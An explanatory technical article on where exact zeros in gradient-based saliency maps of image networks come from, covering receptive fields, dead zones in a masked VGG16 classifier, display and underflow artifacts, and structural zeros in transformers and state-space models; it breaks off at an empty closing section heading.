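# Exact zeros in gradient-based explanation maps: where they come from and what they show

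## What is a gradient-based explanation map, and what is a receptive field?

A gradient-based explanation map, or saliency map, is an image-sized array of scores meant to show which parts of an image mattered to one output of a neural network. The scores come from gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a very small change in the image or in some intermediate value inside the network. People usually view the map as a heatmap laid over the image, often to check whether a classifier relies on the object itself or on something incidental. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, mention models that recognised horses from copyright watermarks and pneumonia from metal tokens.

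An explanation map can be exactly zero over a region the network ignores, but also over one that is still connected to the network's output. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a photograph classifier while holding at zero every weight that would carry information onward from the bottom nine of the fourteen rows in its last convolutional layer. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of a 224-row image (24% of its area) could not affect the output. One type of map, HiResCAM, was exactly zero on those rows and on the 82 rows above them, which together make up 61% of the image. The zeros don't show that the network ignored the additional 37%, because those pixels are still connected to the output.

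If no path of connections leads from a region to the output, we can safely conclude that the model did not use that region, because changing it cannot alter the output on any image. We cannot conclude this from a zero that comes from how the map converts gradients into a picture, or from a gradient that is zero on this image but would be nonzero on another.

### From pixels to a class score

The maps in question mostly explain convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. In a convolutional layer a filter, which is a small grid of weights, slides across the input. At each position the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. For a greyscale image $\xi$ and a $k \times k$ filter $F$, the result at position $(i,j)$ is

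$$A_{i,j} = \sum_{p,q=1}^{k} \xi_{i+p-1,\;j+q-1}\, F_{p,q}.$$

The grid $A$ is called a feature map, and each position in it is a cell. The formula shows that each cell depends only on a $k \times k$ patch of the layer below. A layer has many filters and therefore many feature maps. The last convolutional layer of the masked classifier above has 256 feature maps, each $14 \times 14$ cells.

Convolutional networks usually also use ReLUs and max pooling. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Max pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The network ends with one or more fully connected layers, in which every unit takes all the values of the previous layer as input. The last of these layers produces one number per class, called the class score or logit. A softmax function then converts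 the class scores into probabilities.

Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) point out in their tutorial, *Robust Explainability*, that the output to explain can be either the class score or the probability. The choice can affect where zeros appear, because the softmax probability of one class depends on the scores of all classes. A region could have no effect on the score for "dog" and still lower the probability of "dog" by raising the score for "wolf". Draelos and Carin use the class score, as do Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

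### The gradient as a sum over paths

The derivative of the class score with respect to a pixel is how much the score changes per unit change in the pixel, in the limit of a very small change. The gradient consists of these derivatives for all pixels. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) use this kind of derivative to measure a pixel's impact on a unit. They note that in most networks it depends on the image as well as the weights.

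The chain rule gives such a derivative as a sum over all paths from the pixel to the class score. A path is a chain of connections that starts at the pixel, passes from unit to unit through the layers, and ends at the class score. Each step along a path has a local derivative, and the path adds the product of these local derivatives to the sum.

For example, suppose a pixel with value $x$ feeds two units, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1-2x)$, and the class score is $s = 4h_1 + 3h_2$. The local derivative of a ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. At $x = 0.25$ both units are active. The path through $h_1$ contributes $2 \times 4 = 8$ to the derivative of the score and the path through $h_2$ contributes $-2 \times 3 = -6$. The derivative is therefore 2, so raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02. At $x = 0.75$ the input to the second ReLU is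 negative, so the second path contributes nothing and the derivative is 8. The derivative changes with the input even though the connections stay the same.

The same bookkeeping works at full scale. In deriving the weights that Grad-CAM uses, Taimeskhanov and colleagues arrive at a sum of this kind for a stack of $L$ fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. The derivative of the class score with respect to one value $c_{i_0}$ entering the stack is

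$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial c_{i_0}} = \sum_{i_1,\dots,i_{L-1}} \mathbb{1}\{a^{(1)}_{i_1} > 0,\dots,a^{(L-1)}_{i_{L-1}} > 0\} \prod_{p=1}^{L} W^{(p)}_{i_p,\,i_{p-1}},$$

where $W^{(p)}$ holds the weights of layer $p$, $a^{(p)}$ holds that layer's values before the ReLU, and $i_L$ is the unit for the class score. Every term is one path. The product is the product of its weights, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if all the ReLUs on the path have positive inputs and 0 otherwise.

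This sum can be zero for different reasons. There may be no path, or every candidate path may run through a weight fixed at zero, which amounts to the same thing. Paths may exist, but the ReLUs block all of them on this image. Or the positive and negative terms may cancel. You can't tell from the zero alone which of these happened.

### At the pixels or at a late feature map

Draelos and Carin call explanation methods input-level if they follow the gradient all the way back to the image, and output-level if they stop at an intermediate layer.

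The simplest input-level map is the plain gradient. As the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes, one runs the image through the network, computes the derivative of the chosen class score with respect to every pixel, and displays either the absolute values or the positive and negative values separately. A variant, gradient times input, multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. Both methods score each pixel separately, so a zero in the map refers to the pixel at that position. Draelos and Carin describe the typical result as having a "white noise" appearance, which in practice keeps such maps from being specific to a class.

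Output-level maps look cleaner, which partly explains their popularity, including in medical imaging. The best known are the CAM family, named after the original method, class activation mapping. These methods usually stop at the last convolutional layer and combine its feature maps into one coarse grid. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its spatially averaged gradient and sums the results. HiResCAM multiplies each feature-map cell by its own gradient and sums over the feature maps. Standard practice is then to set negative values to zero, rescale the grid to between 0 and 1, and upsample it to the size of the image, usually by interpolation.

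*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of class activation mapping (CAM) methods, concludes that their maps should not be treated as interchangeable, because the methods are used to answer different questions and work by different mechanisms. It recommends that researchers report, among other things, the target of the explanation and the source of the evidence. Both affect how to interpret a zero. A zero from the plain gradient applies to a pixel, whereas a zero from HiResCAM applies to a cell in a late layer, which upsampling then spreads over a patch of pixels.

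When a grid of 14 by 14 cells is stretched over a 224-pixel image, each cell covers a square about 16 pixels wide. Draelos and Carin consider this stretching acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships, so a cell at the top left of the grid corresponds to the top left of the image. That reasonably justifies the position of each square, but it doesn't establish how much of the image each cell depends on.

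### The receptive field, the seen region and the dead zone

The theoretical receptive field of a unit consists of all the input pixels that the architecture allows to affect it. Pixels outside it have no influence on the unit's value whatever the weights are, and the corresponding derivatives are exactly zero. Its size follows from the layer settings alone. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the rule. Start from a single cell, so that the width is $r = 1$, and work back towards the image. At each layer with filter width $k$ and stride $s$ (the number of positions the filter moves at each step), the width in the layer below is

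$$r_{\text{below}} = s \cdot r + (k - s).$$

Two successive convolutions with $3 \times 3$ filters and stride 1 thus give a width of 3 and then 5. The masked classifier is a variant of VGG16, a standard architecture with thirteen such convolutions. Four pooling layers, each of width 2 and stride 2, lie between the image and the last feature maps. Applying the rule through all these layers shows that a cell about 16 pixels wide in the finished map can depend on a patch up to 196 pixels wide, most of the width of the image. Near the border, part of that patch covers the padding that the network adds around the image.

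Some pixels in the patch affect the unit more than others. Luo and colleagues define the effective receptive field as the part of the patch with a non-negligible effect on the unit. They find that it is much smaller than the theoretical receptive field, and that influence fades outwards in roughly a bell curve.

The same idea applies to the final output. The seen region is the set of input pixels with at least one unbroken path to that output. The dead zone (Taimeskhanov and colleagues' term) is the set of pixels with no such path. For a pixel in the dead zone, the sum over paths is empty on every image, and changing the pixel can never change the output.

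An ordinary image classifier usually has no dead zone. Its final stage is either a fully connected layer, which has a weight for every cell of every feature map, or a global average pooling layer, which averages all the cells of each feature map. Every cell therefore contributes to the class score, and the cells' receptive fields together normally cover the image. An unusual exception is a network with a layer whose stride exceeds the width of its filter. The filter then skips some positions, which can leave holes in the receptive field.

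Dead zones are more common for other outputs, such as those in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a label to each pixel. The output for one pixel may depend on only part of the image, and Luo and colleagues give this as a reason to make sure receptive fields are large enough. In a classifier, a dead zone usually exists because someone created it, as with the masked weights. If an unmodified classifier produces a map that is exactly zero over half the image, other causes should therefore be considered before a missing path.

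### Three meanings of "the model ignores it"

The claim that a model ignores something can be strong or weak. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish three strengths of this claim, which they call functional nulls. "Functional" means that the claim concerns only the model as a mathematical function, not the data. A region can carry plenty of information about the right answer and still be functionally null because the model doesn't use it.

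Write $f$ for the output, $x_j$ for one feature of the input (here a pixel), and $x_{-j}$ for all the other features. The global functional null holds if $f$ does not depend on $x_j$ anywhere. Formally, there is a function $g$ of the other features alone such that

$$f(x) = g(x_{-j}) \quad \text{for every possible input } x.$$

Put differently, take any two inputs that agree everywhere except at pixel $j$, and the outputs are equal. The local functional null at an input $x$ makes the same demand only in a neighbourhood of $x$: the equation must hold for all inputs close enough to this one. The pointwise functional null at $x$ asks only that the derivative vanish there,

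$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j} = 0,$$

assuming that $f$ has a derivative at $x$. The terminology in the paper is not quite steady. When Raskutti and colleagues turn to saliency maps they attach the word "local" to the derivative condition, which by their own definitions is the pointwise null.

Under suitable smoothness conditions, the global null implies the local null, and the local null implies the pointwise null. The first implication holds because an equation that is true for all inputs is true for those near $x$. For the second, suppose that $f$ stays constant when $x_j$ changes slightly. Then the change in output divided by the change in $x_j$ is zero for every small enough step, so its limit, the derivative, is also zero.

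Neither converse holds in general. A derivative describes only the response to an infinitesimal change, so it can be zero at a point even if the function is not constant around that point. Likewise, a function that stays constant under small changes to a region of one image may still respond to that region in a different image, or to a large change to the region in the same image.

A dead zone gives the global null for each of its pixels and for the region as a whole, since one can change the pixels one at a time without changing the output. A plain gradient map that is zero over a region establishes only the pointwise null, at one image. If a network consists only of convolutions, ReLUs, max pooling and fully connected layers, though, its class score is piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible images divides into pieces and the score is a linear function plus a constant on each.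 Inside such a piece, a zero derivative extends to a neighbourhood of the image, so the pointwise null implies the local null. But the piece may be very small, and the gradient contains no information about its size.

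## Is the gradient outside the effective receptive field zero or only small?

The gradient is exactly zero outside a unit's theoretical receptive field. Inside that field but outside the effective receptive field, it is small but generally not zero. The two cases are easy to confuse because both usually look black in a picture.

The effective receptive field depends on a chosen cut-off. *Mamba meets crack segmentation* (He and Wang, 2024) defines it as the set of pixels whose derivative reaches a threshold $T$. If $T$ is positive, a pixel can have a nonzero derivative and still lie outside the field. The claim that the gradient is exactly zero outside the effective receptive field is therefore false in general. It holds only if "effective" means the seen region that remains after connections are cut, as in the masked classifier.

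### Why the gradient fades towards the edge

Luo and colleagues derive the fading from backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients by working backwards from the output one layer at a time. Consider a stack of $n$ convolutional layers with stride 1, a single feature map per layer and no ReLUs. In one dimension, each filter has $k$ weights $w_0,\dots,w_{k-1}$. Let $g_p(i)$ be the derivative of the chosen unit with respect to position $i$ in layer $p$. In the unit's own layer, $g$ is 1 at the unit and 0 everywhere else. One step backwards gives

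$$g_{p-1}(i) = \sum_{a=0}^{k-1} w_a\, g_p(i-a),$$

which is a convolution of the gradient with the filter. With $k=3$ and all weights equal to 1, the gradient after one step is 1, 1, 1. After two steps it is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, and after three it is 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. After $n$ steps the values are the coefficients of

$$(1 + z + z^2 + \dots + z^{k-1})^n.$$

For $k=2$ these are the binomial coefficients. Because every weight is 1, each coefficient counts the paths from one pixel to the unit. A central pixel has many paths, the outermost pixel has one, and pixels beyond it have none.

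To find the width of this distribution, divide the coefficients by $k^n$. They then become probabilities: the chance that $n$ independent random steps, each equally likely to be $0, 1, \dots, k-1$, add up to a given total. A single step has variance $(k^2-1)/12$, and the variances of independent steps add, so the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

By the central limit theorem, the distribution approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, as $n$ grows. Luo and colleagues take $\sigma$ as the size of the effective receptive field, roughly its radius. $\sigma$ grows as $\sqrt{n}$, while the theoretical width, $n(k-1)+1$, grows linearly with $n$, so the effective field shrinks as a share of the theoretical field, as $1/\sqrt{n}$. In two dimensions, the gradient for filters of ones is the product of two such one-dimensional gradients, so it approaches a two-dimensional bell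 curve.

The result does not depend on unit weights. Positive weights that sum to 1 act as unequal step probabilities, and the bell shape remains. If the weights are random with mean zero, the expected gradient is zero at every pixel because positive and negative values balance, but the variance of the gradient has the same bell shape. ReLUs only multiply that variance by a constant at each layer, provided their on-off states are independent of the weights and of the gradients arriving from above. Real networks do not satisfy this assumption exactly.

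A Gaussian never reaches zero, but the real gradient is exactly zero outside the theoretical receptive field. The Gaussian therefore describes the middle of the field well but is useless for locating exact zeros, which follow from the layer settings.

### Ten layers in one dimension

Ten layers with filters of width 3 and stride 1 have a theoretical receptive field $1 + 10 \times 2 = 21$ pixels wide, according to the closed formula in *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution* (2025). The table below shows the gradients when all weights equal 1. Its last column shows each pixel's brightness in a picture with 256 grey levels, where the largest gradient gets level 255.

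| Distance from centre (pixels) | Gradient | Grey level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8953 | 255 |
| 1 | 8350 | 238 |
| 2 | 6765 | 193 |
| 3 | 4740 | 135 |
| 4 | 2850 | 81 |
| 5 | 1452 | 41 |
| 6 | 615 | 18 |
| 7 | 210 | 6 |
| 8 | 55 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 or more | 0 | 0 |

The standard deviation is $\sqrt{10 \times 8/12} \approx 2.6$ pixels, and the central 11 pixels account for 97% of the total gradient. The output rises by 8953 when the central pixel is raised by 1, and by 1 when the outermost pixel is raised by the same amount. Changing a pixel 11 positions from the centre does not change the output. With forty layers instead of ten, the theoretical field would widen from 21 to 81 pixels, but the standard deviation would only double, to 5.2.

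In the two-dimensional version, the theoretical field has $21 \times 21 = 441$ pixels. In their experiments, Luo and colleagues count a pixel as part of the effective field if its gradient exceeds 4.55% of the central one. By that rule, 137 pixels belong to the effective field, and the 304 outside it all have nonzero gradients.

### What the original experiments found

Luo and colleagues tested the theory on artificial networks of increasing depth with $3 \times 3$ filters. They averaged over 20 runs with different random seeds, partly because inactive ReLUs can make the gradient vanish entirely on a single input. Plotted against depth on logarithmic axes, the size of the effective field had a slope of 0.56, and its ratio to the theoretical field had a slope of −0.43. These are fairly close to the predicted slopes of 0.5 and −0.5.

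They then replaced three of 15 ordinary convolutional layers with either stride-2 layers, which subsample the image, or dilated layers, whose filter weights have gaps between them. Either change enlarged the effective field considerably. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, made the field smaller.

Training also enlarged the effective field. In a network that labels street scenes pixel by pixel, the top units had a theoretical field 505 pixels wide, and the diameter of their effective field grew from about 100 pixels to almost 150 during training. The effective field also grew in a classifier of $32 \times 32$ images.

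Later measurements do not support the $\sqrt{n}$ rule for trained networks. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, fitted bell curves to the effective receptive fields of nine pretrained networks from the ResNet family, which uses skip connections. Theoretical widths ranged from 427 to 1451 pixels, but the fitted standard deviations all lay between about 57 and 97 pixels. ResNet-152 has roughly three times as many layers as ResNet-50, but its effective field was slightly smaller.

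Those theoretical fields are all wider than the 224-pixel images, so for a cell near the centre, distance alone doesn't make any pixel's gradient exactly zero. The gradients at the border aren't very small either. If the curve fitted to ResNet-152 holds as far as the corners of the image, the average gradient there is still about 3% of the peak.

Kim and colleagues also found a fine checkerboard of strong and weak pixels inside the bell. It arises when a filter of odd width moves two positions at a time, because some pixels then fall under the filter more often than their neighbours. Kim and colleagues call the weak pixels "partially dead", but unlike pixels in a dead zone, these still contribute a little on any image.

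### Measurements on current architectures

Recent work on convolutional networks still finds concentrated fields. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) reports that in ResNet-50, measured on 5,000 photographs, the field's standard deviation grew by an average factor of 2.29 from one stage to the next. This is close to the factor of 2 by which each stage shrinks the grid, so most of the growth appears to follow the subsampling. In *UniConvNet*, Wang and Xi (2025) compared ResNet-101 with SLaK-T and UniRepLKNet-T, two newer networks that use very large filters. ResNet-101 had a small, nearly Gaussian field. The networks with large filters had much wider fields without the bell shape, as expected, because the Gaussian comes from stacking many small filters.

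Exact zeros remain common in networks that output an image and have few layers. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), on medical image reconstruction, lists theoretical receptive field widths of 49, 143 and 331 pixels for networks of depth 1, 2 and 3. In the shallowest network, the gradient of an output pixel is exactly zero outside a $49 \times 49$ square of the input.

Transformers instead cut the image into patches and use attention, which lets each patch draw on every other patch. With unrestricted attention, the theoretical receptive field is the whole image from the first layer on, so distance produces no exact zeros. The effective field can still be narrower. *MFil-Mamba* (2026) shows an effective field that is centred on the unit but spans the image in the transformer DeiT-S, and a local one in Swin-T, which restricts attention to windows. Receptive fields also depend on training.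 In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026), they widened from layer to layer in trained vision transformers but hardly at all in untrained ones.

State-space models such as Mamba can have exact zeros of another kind. They read the patches one after another, updating a running summary called the hidden state and computing an output at each patch. Each output depends on the current patch and earlier ones, but not on later ones. If the scan runs in reading order, the output at an early patch has zero gradient with respect to the lower part of the image. *SF-Mamba* (Yoshimura, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) shows this in MambaVision, which scans in only one direction. Up to the Mamba blocks of its third stage, only the earlier convolutions carry information upward from lower patches, and only over a limited distance. Later attention layers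 provide the missing connections, so these zeros occur in the gradients of intermediate units, not in those of the class score.

Other models avoid the restriction by scanning in several directions. Their effective receptive fields cover the whole image but often have a bright cross through the centre. He and Wang attribute the cross to the hidden state, which compresses older patches more than recent ones, so the patches just before the centre on each scanning route have the most influence.

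Most of these comparisons are pictures without numbers, published to promote a new architecture. *Vision Non-Causal Trapezoidal Mamba* (2026) presents its own model as the only one of those tested that has a smooth, symmetric field across the whole image, and *MFil-Mamba* makes a similar claim for a different model. Such pictures are decent evidence about the general shape of a field but poor evidence about whether the gradient in a dark area is zero.

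### How a small gradient comes to look like zero

The most common cause is the colour scale. Software usually divides a map by its maximum and stores the result in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. Any value below about 1/510 of the maximum then rounds to level 0. This affects four of the 21 pixels in the one-dimensional example and 200 of the 441 in the two-dimensional version, although all 441 gradients are positive. A single extreme value can make the rest of a map round to 0, because it raises the maximum that every other value is divided by.

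Processing before the display can also create zeros. He and Wang describe a common recipe for picturing effective receptive fields:

1. Add up the gradients of the central units over all output feature maps.
2. Set negative values to zero.
3. Sum over the images and colour channels.
4. Add 1 and take the logarithm to base 10.
5. Divide by the maximum.

The second step removes negative gradients of any size, so a pixel that strongly lowers the output can come out black. In the one-dimensional example, the logarithm raises the outermost pixel from grey level 0 to level 19. But if all the gradients were a million times smaller, the logarithm would be almost a straight line over their range, and the outermost pixel would return to level 0. Adding 1 before taking the logarithm can also erase a small value completely, because in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic 1 plus anything below about $6 \times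 10^{-8}$ is exactly 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

The gradient can also become zero during backpropagation through underflow, when a number too small for the format rounds to zero. The smallest positive number in the 16-bit half-precision format is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. If the ten layers of the two-dimensional example use filters whose nine weights are all $1/9$, the gradient at a corner of the field is $9^{-10}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-10}$. In half precision it becomes zero at the eighth step backwards, while in 32-bit arithmetic it stays nonzero.

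### Telling a small gradient from an exact zero

The test is whether entries in the raw gradient array equal zero before any clipping, rescaling or conversion to colours. Using the raw array excludes every zero that the display introduced.

Repeating the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic, or starting backpropagation from a large number instead of 1, can rule out underflow. The larger starting value multiplies every gradient by the same factor, so small values move back into the range that the format can represent, while an exact zero stays zero. In the half-precision example, starting from 1024 is enough to recover the corner pixel's gradient.

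A zero that remains after both tests is probably exact, but it may not be structural. For a network made of convolutions, ReLUs, pooling and fully connected layers, one can check whether it is structural by counting paths. This involves replacing every nonzero weight with 1, removing the ReLUs, and making each pooling layer add its inputs. As in the example with unit weights, the gradient of this modified network is positive wherever a path exists and zero elsewhere, whatever the image. Very deep networks may need smaller positive weights to keep the counts from overflowing.

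*Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) studies models that predict functions from sample points rather than classify images. On one task, with sawtooth-shaped data, five trained models had gradients of exactly zero even though paths still connected their inputs to their outputs. The gradients were zero because training had left the models predicting the mean of the data regardless of the input.

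## How do masks and missing connections make a gradient exactly zero?

The zeros in those five models came from training, since every path was still in place. A structural zero comes from the connections. If every path from a pixel to the class score includes a weight fixed at zero, each term in the sum over paths is zero, so the derivative is zero on every image, just as if there were no paths.

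Such a pixel is a global functional null, which can be shown without derivatives. A unit that multiplies an incoming value by zero gives the same result whatever the value is, so no change in the pixel can pass through that unit, however large the change and whatever the other pixels are. In this case, a zero gradient does prove that the pixel has no effect on the model's output.

A zero gradient shows that the output doesn't depend on a pixel only when the zero factors come from weights or missing connections. A rounding step also has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, yet it turns 0.4 into 0 and 0.6 into 1. If a network began by rounding each pixel to black or white, its gradient would be zero on practically every image, even though its output could depend on every pixel. Steps that keep some parts of an image and drop the rest can cause the same problem.

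### Finding structural zeros with software

Hill and Dalle (2025), in *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger*, describe how software can find these zeros by reducing the chain rule to yes-or-no questions. Their aim is to speed up the calculation of large tables of derivatives, where it saves work to know in advance which entries are zero. Suppose one step of a program computes $\gamma = \varphi(\alpha, \beta)$ from two earlier values. For a given pixel, let $d_\alpha$ be 1 if $\alpha$ has a nonzero derivative with respect to that pixel and 0 if not, and define $d_\beta$ and $d_\gamma$ likewise. Let $r_\alpha$ be 1 if $\varphi$ responds to $\alpha$, meaning that its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is nonzero, and 0 if not, and define $r_\beta$ likewise. Then

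$$d_\gamma \le \max(r_\alpha d_\alpha,\; r_\beta d_\beta).$$

In words, $\gamma$ can have a nonzero derivative with respect to a pixel only if $\varphi$ responds to $\alpha$ and $\alpha$ responds to the pixel, or if the same holds for $\beta$. The sign is $\le$ rather than $=$ because two nonzero contributions can cancel.

$\varphi$ responds to an argument globally if it responds at at least one possible value, and locally if it responds at the values produced by the current input. A ReLU is always globally responsive, but it is locally responsive only when its input is positive. Zeros in the global pattern hold for every input, while the extra zeros in the local pattern depend on the input.

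*asdex* (2026) presents a similar tool for the Python library JAX and states that the tool's pattern may contain false positives but never misses a nonzero derivative. If a network has no rounding or similar steps, a zero in such a pattern is therefore safe evidence that the output does not depend on the pixel, while a nonzero entry shows only that it may.

Hill and Dalle classify multiplication as responsive to both factors, even where one is zero. A detector that follows this rule could miss a mask applied by multiplying values by zero, and would then report more connections than exist. Deleting the masked connections from the program first avoids this.

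### Six pixels and four cells

A small example shows how a mask on cells produces zero gradients at some pixels. A filter with weights 1, 2, 1 slides along a row of six pixels, $x_1$ to $x_6$. Without padding, the filter fits in four positions and produces four cells. The output adds the first two cells and gives the other two a weight of zero.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_5$ | $x_6$ | Weight in output |
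|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient of output | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |

The output is $x_1 + 3x_2 + 3x_3 + x_4$, which equals 8 when all six pixels equal 1. Raising the dead pixels, 5 and 6, to 100 changes cell 3 from 4 to 103 and cell 4 from 4 to 301, but the output stays at 8 because both cells are masked.

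The mask removes half of the cells but disconnects only a third of the pixels. A pixel is dead only if the mask covers every cell it feeds. Pixel 4 is at the centre of the patch for cell 3, which is masked, but it is also at the edge of the patch for cell 2, so it stays connected. Adding a ReLU after each cell could block more pixels on some inputs, but it could not reconnect pixels 5 and 6.

A pixel can also be a global functional null if it has paths to the output but their contributions always cancel. Suppose the output were cell 1 minus twice cell 2, or $x_1 - 3x_3 - 2x_4$. Pixel 2 has two paths to this output, and their contributions of 2 and −2 cancel on every input. A missing path is therefore sufficient for global irrelevance but not necessary. In a trained network with ReLUs, exact cancellation on every image would be very unlikely, because the ReLUs switch paths on and off separately.

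### The dead zone of the masked VGG16

Taimeskhanov and colleagues applied the same kind of mask to a full-size classifier based on VGG16. The standard VGG16 has five blocks, each with two or three convolutional layers and a final max pooling layer, followed by three fully connected layers. They removed the last pooling layer, which leaves a grid of $14 \times 14$ cells instead of $7 \times 7$, so that many cells can be masked without severely impairing the network.

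The first fully connected layer has 4,096 units, and each unit has a weight for every cell of all 256 feature maps, which makes about 206 million weights. The researchers set the weights for the bottom nine rows of cells, about 132 million, permanently to zero and left them out of training. Every path from the convolutional layers to a class score passes through this layer, so there is no way around the mask. (Anyone who reimplements the model should know that a figure caption in the 2024 paper indexes the five remaining rows as the lowest five. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, their restatement for the IJCAI conference in 2025, correctly index them as the first five.)

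Tracing the lower edge of the fifth row of cells back to the image locates the dead zone. Each $3 \times 3$ convolution moves the edge down by one row. Each pooling layer doubles the edge's row number, because one pooled row covers two rows of its input.

1. The three convolutions of the fifth block move the edge from row 5 to row 8.
2. Pooling and the three convolutions of the fourth block move it to $2 \times 8 + 3 = 19$.
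3. Pooling and the three convolutions of the third block move it to $2 \times 19 + 3 = 41$.
4. Pooling and the two convolutions of the second block move it to $2 \times 41 + 2 = 84$.
5. Pooling and the two convolutions of the first block move it to $2 \times 84 + 2 = 170$.

The receptive field gives the same answer. Four pooling layers put neighbouring cells 16 pixels apart, so the fifth row of cells is centred between pixel rows 72 and 73. Its receptive field spans 196 pixel rows, 98 in each direction, and so ends at row 170. The gradient is therefore exactly zero in rows 171 to 224. These rows make up only 24% of the image, although the mask covers 64% of the cells.

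The same arithmetic gives the smallest mask that creates a dead zone. If the top $k$ rows of cells keep their weights, the last connected pixel row is $16k + 90$ or 224, whichever is smaller.

| Rows of cells kept | Last connected pixel row | Dead pixel rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106 | 118 (53%) |
| 5 | 170 | 54 (24%) |
| 8 | 218 | 6 (3%) |
| 9 or more | 224 | 0 |

Masking the bottom five rows of cells, more than a third of the grid, would therefore leave no dead pixels. Even if only the top row of cells kept its weights, the output could still depend on almost half of the image.

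The boundary at row 170 is exact but probably hard to find in a gradient map, because few paths start near the edge of a receptive field and max pooling passes the gradient only to the largest value in each block. On many images the gradient at row 165 may therefore be tiny or zero, even though that row could influence the output on some other image. The gradient at row 175 is zero on every image because that row cannot influence the output.

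### What the mask costs in accuracy

Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained the masked network and an unmasked version on ImageNet-1k, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. On the validation photographs, the masked network's top prediction was correct 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the unmasked version. The correct class was among the masked network's top five predictions 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the unmasked version. The unmasked version is a fair baseline because it matches the accuracy of the standard VGG16 in the PyTorch library.

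The researchers think the loss is small because ImageNet photographs are centred and their upper part contains enough information. This is plausible, but we can't attribute the five lost percentage points to the dead zone alone, because the mask also removes most of the weights in the first fully connected layer and weakens the influence of many rows that stay connected.

A dead zone can still contain information about the right answer. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature's functional irrelevance coincides with a statistical kind under certain conditions. A feature is statistically irrelevant in this sense if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known. Their result assumes that:

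- the function gives the outcome exactly, without error;
- the function is regular enough in the feature (absolutely continuous, which excludes jumps);
- the feature can take a continuous range of values when the others are held fixed;
- the other features do not already determine its value.

The masked classifier fails the first condition because its top answer is wrong for a third of the validation photographs. The two kinds of irrelevance may therefore differ.

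### Structural zeros in ordinary architectures

Many standard architectures produce structural zeros even when no one adds a mask for an experiment. These zeros usually appear in the gradients of outputs or intermediate values that correspond to one location.

A segmentation network is the simplest case. In the street-scene network that Luo and colleagues measured, each top unit has a theoretical receptive field 505 pixels wide. A unit at the left border of the image therefore has a zero gradient for every pixel more than about 252 columns to its right. Similarly, an object detector built only from convolutions and pooling computes separate scores at each location of a grid. The gradient of a score at one location has a structural zero at every pixel outside that location's receptive field, even though the detector as a whole covers the image.

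Strided $1 \times 1$ filters produce zeros in a regular pattern. ResNets use these filters with stride 2 on some skip connections to shrink the grid. The filter reads every second position in each direction, or one position in four. Kim and colleagues point out in their dead pixel test that this shuts off the flow at the other positions. The gradient through that skip connection is exactly zero there on every image, but the main branch of the block uses larger filters that cover the skipped positions, so the total gradient need not be zero.

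To remove the checkerboard of strong and weak pixels, Kim and colleagues also enlarged the odd-sized filters of pretrained networks by adding a row and a column of zeros. At first the enlarged filters compute exactly what the old ones did, so the zeros in the gradient remain. But the new weights are trainable, and fine-tuning moved them away from zero and removed the checkerboard. Test accuracy on a general classification task fell slightly. A trainable zero weight therefore gives a structural zero only until the next training step, whereas the zero weights in the masked VGG16 stay at zero throughout training.

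In transformers, structural zeros come from restrictions on attention. Attention computes a new value $o_i$ for token $i$ (here an image patch) as a weighted average of values $v_j$ from the tokens it can draw on:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}.$$

The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well tokens $i$ and $j$ match. Ordinary attention takes the exponential of this score, which is always positive, so a weight can be very small but never exactly zero, except through underflow.

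In windowed attention, as in Swin-T, the softmax denominator and the weighted sum of values include only tokens from the same window. Within one attention layer, a token's output therefore has zero gradient with respect to tokens in other windows. These zeros usually disappear with depth, because later layers shift or merge the windows, and a class score that averages over all tokens depends on every window.

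A causal attention mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. It sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity for every later token, which makes $a_{ij}$ exactly zero and removes the later token from the denominator. Adding layers doesn't change this, because every layer passes information only forwards. If a causal model reads an image as 64 patches in order, the output at patch 10 has a zero gradient for patches 11 to 64. A class score taken from the last patch has no structural zeros of this kind, since all the other patches come before it.

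### Why training rarely produces an exact zero

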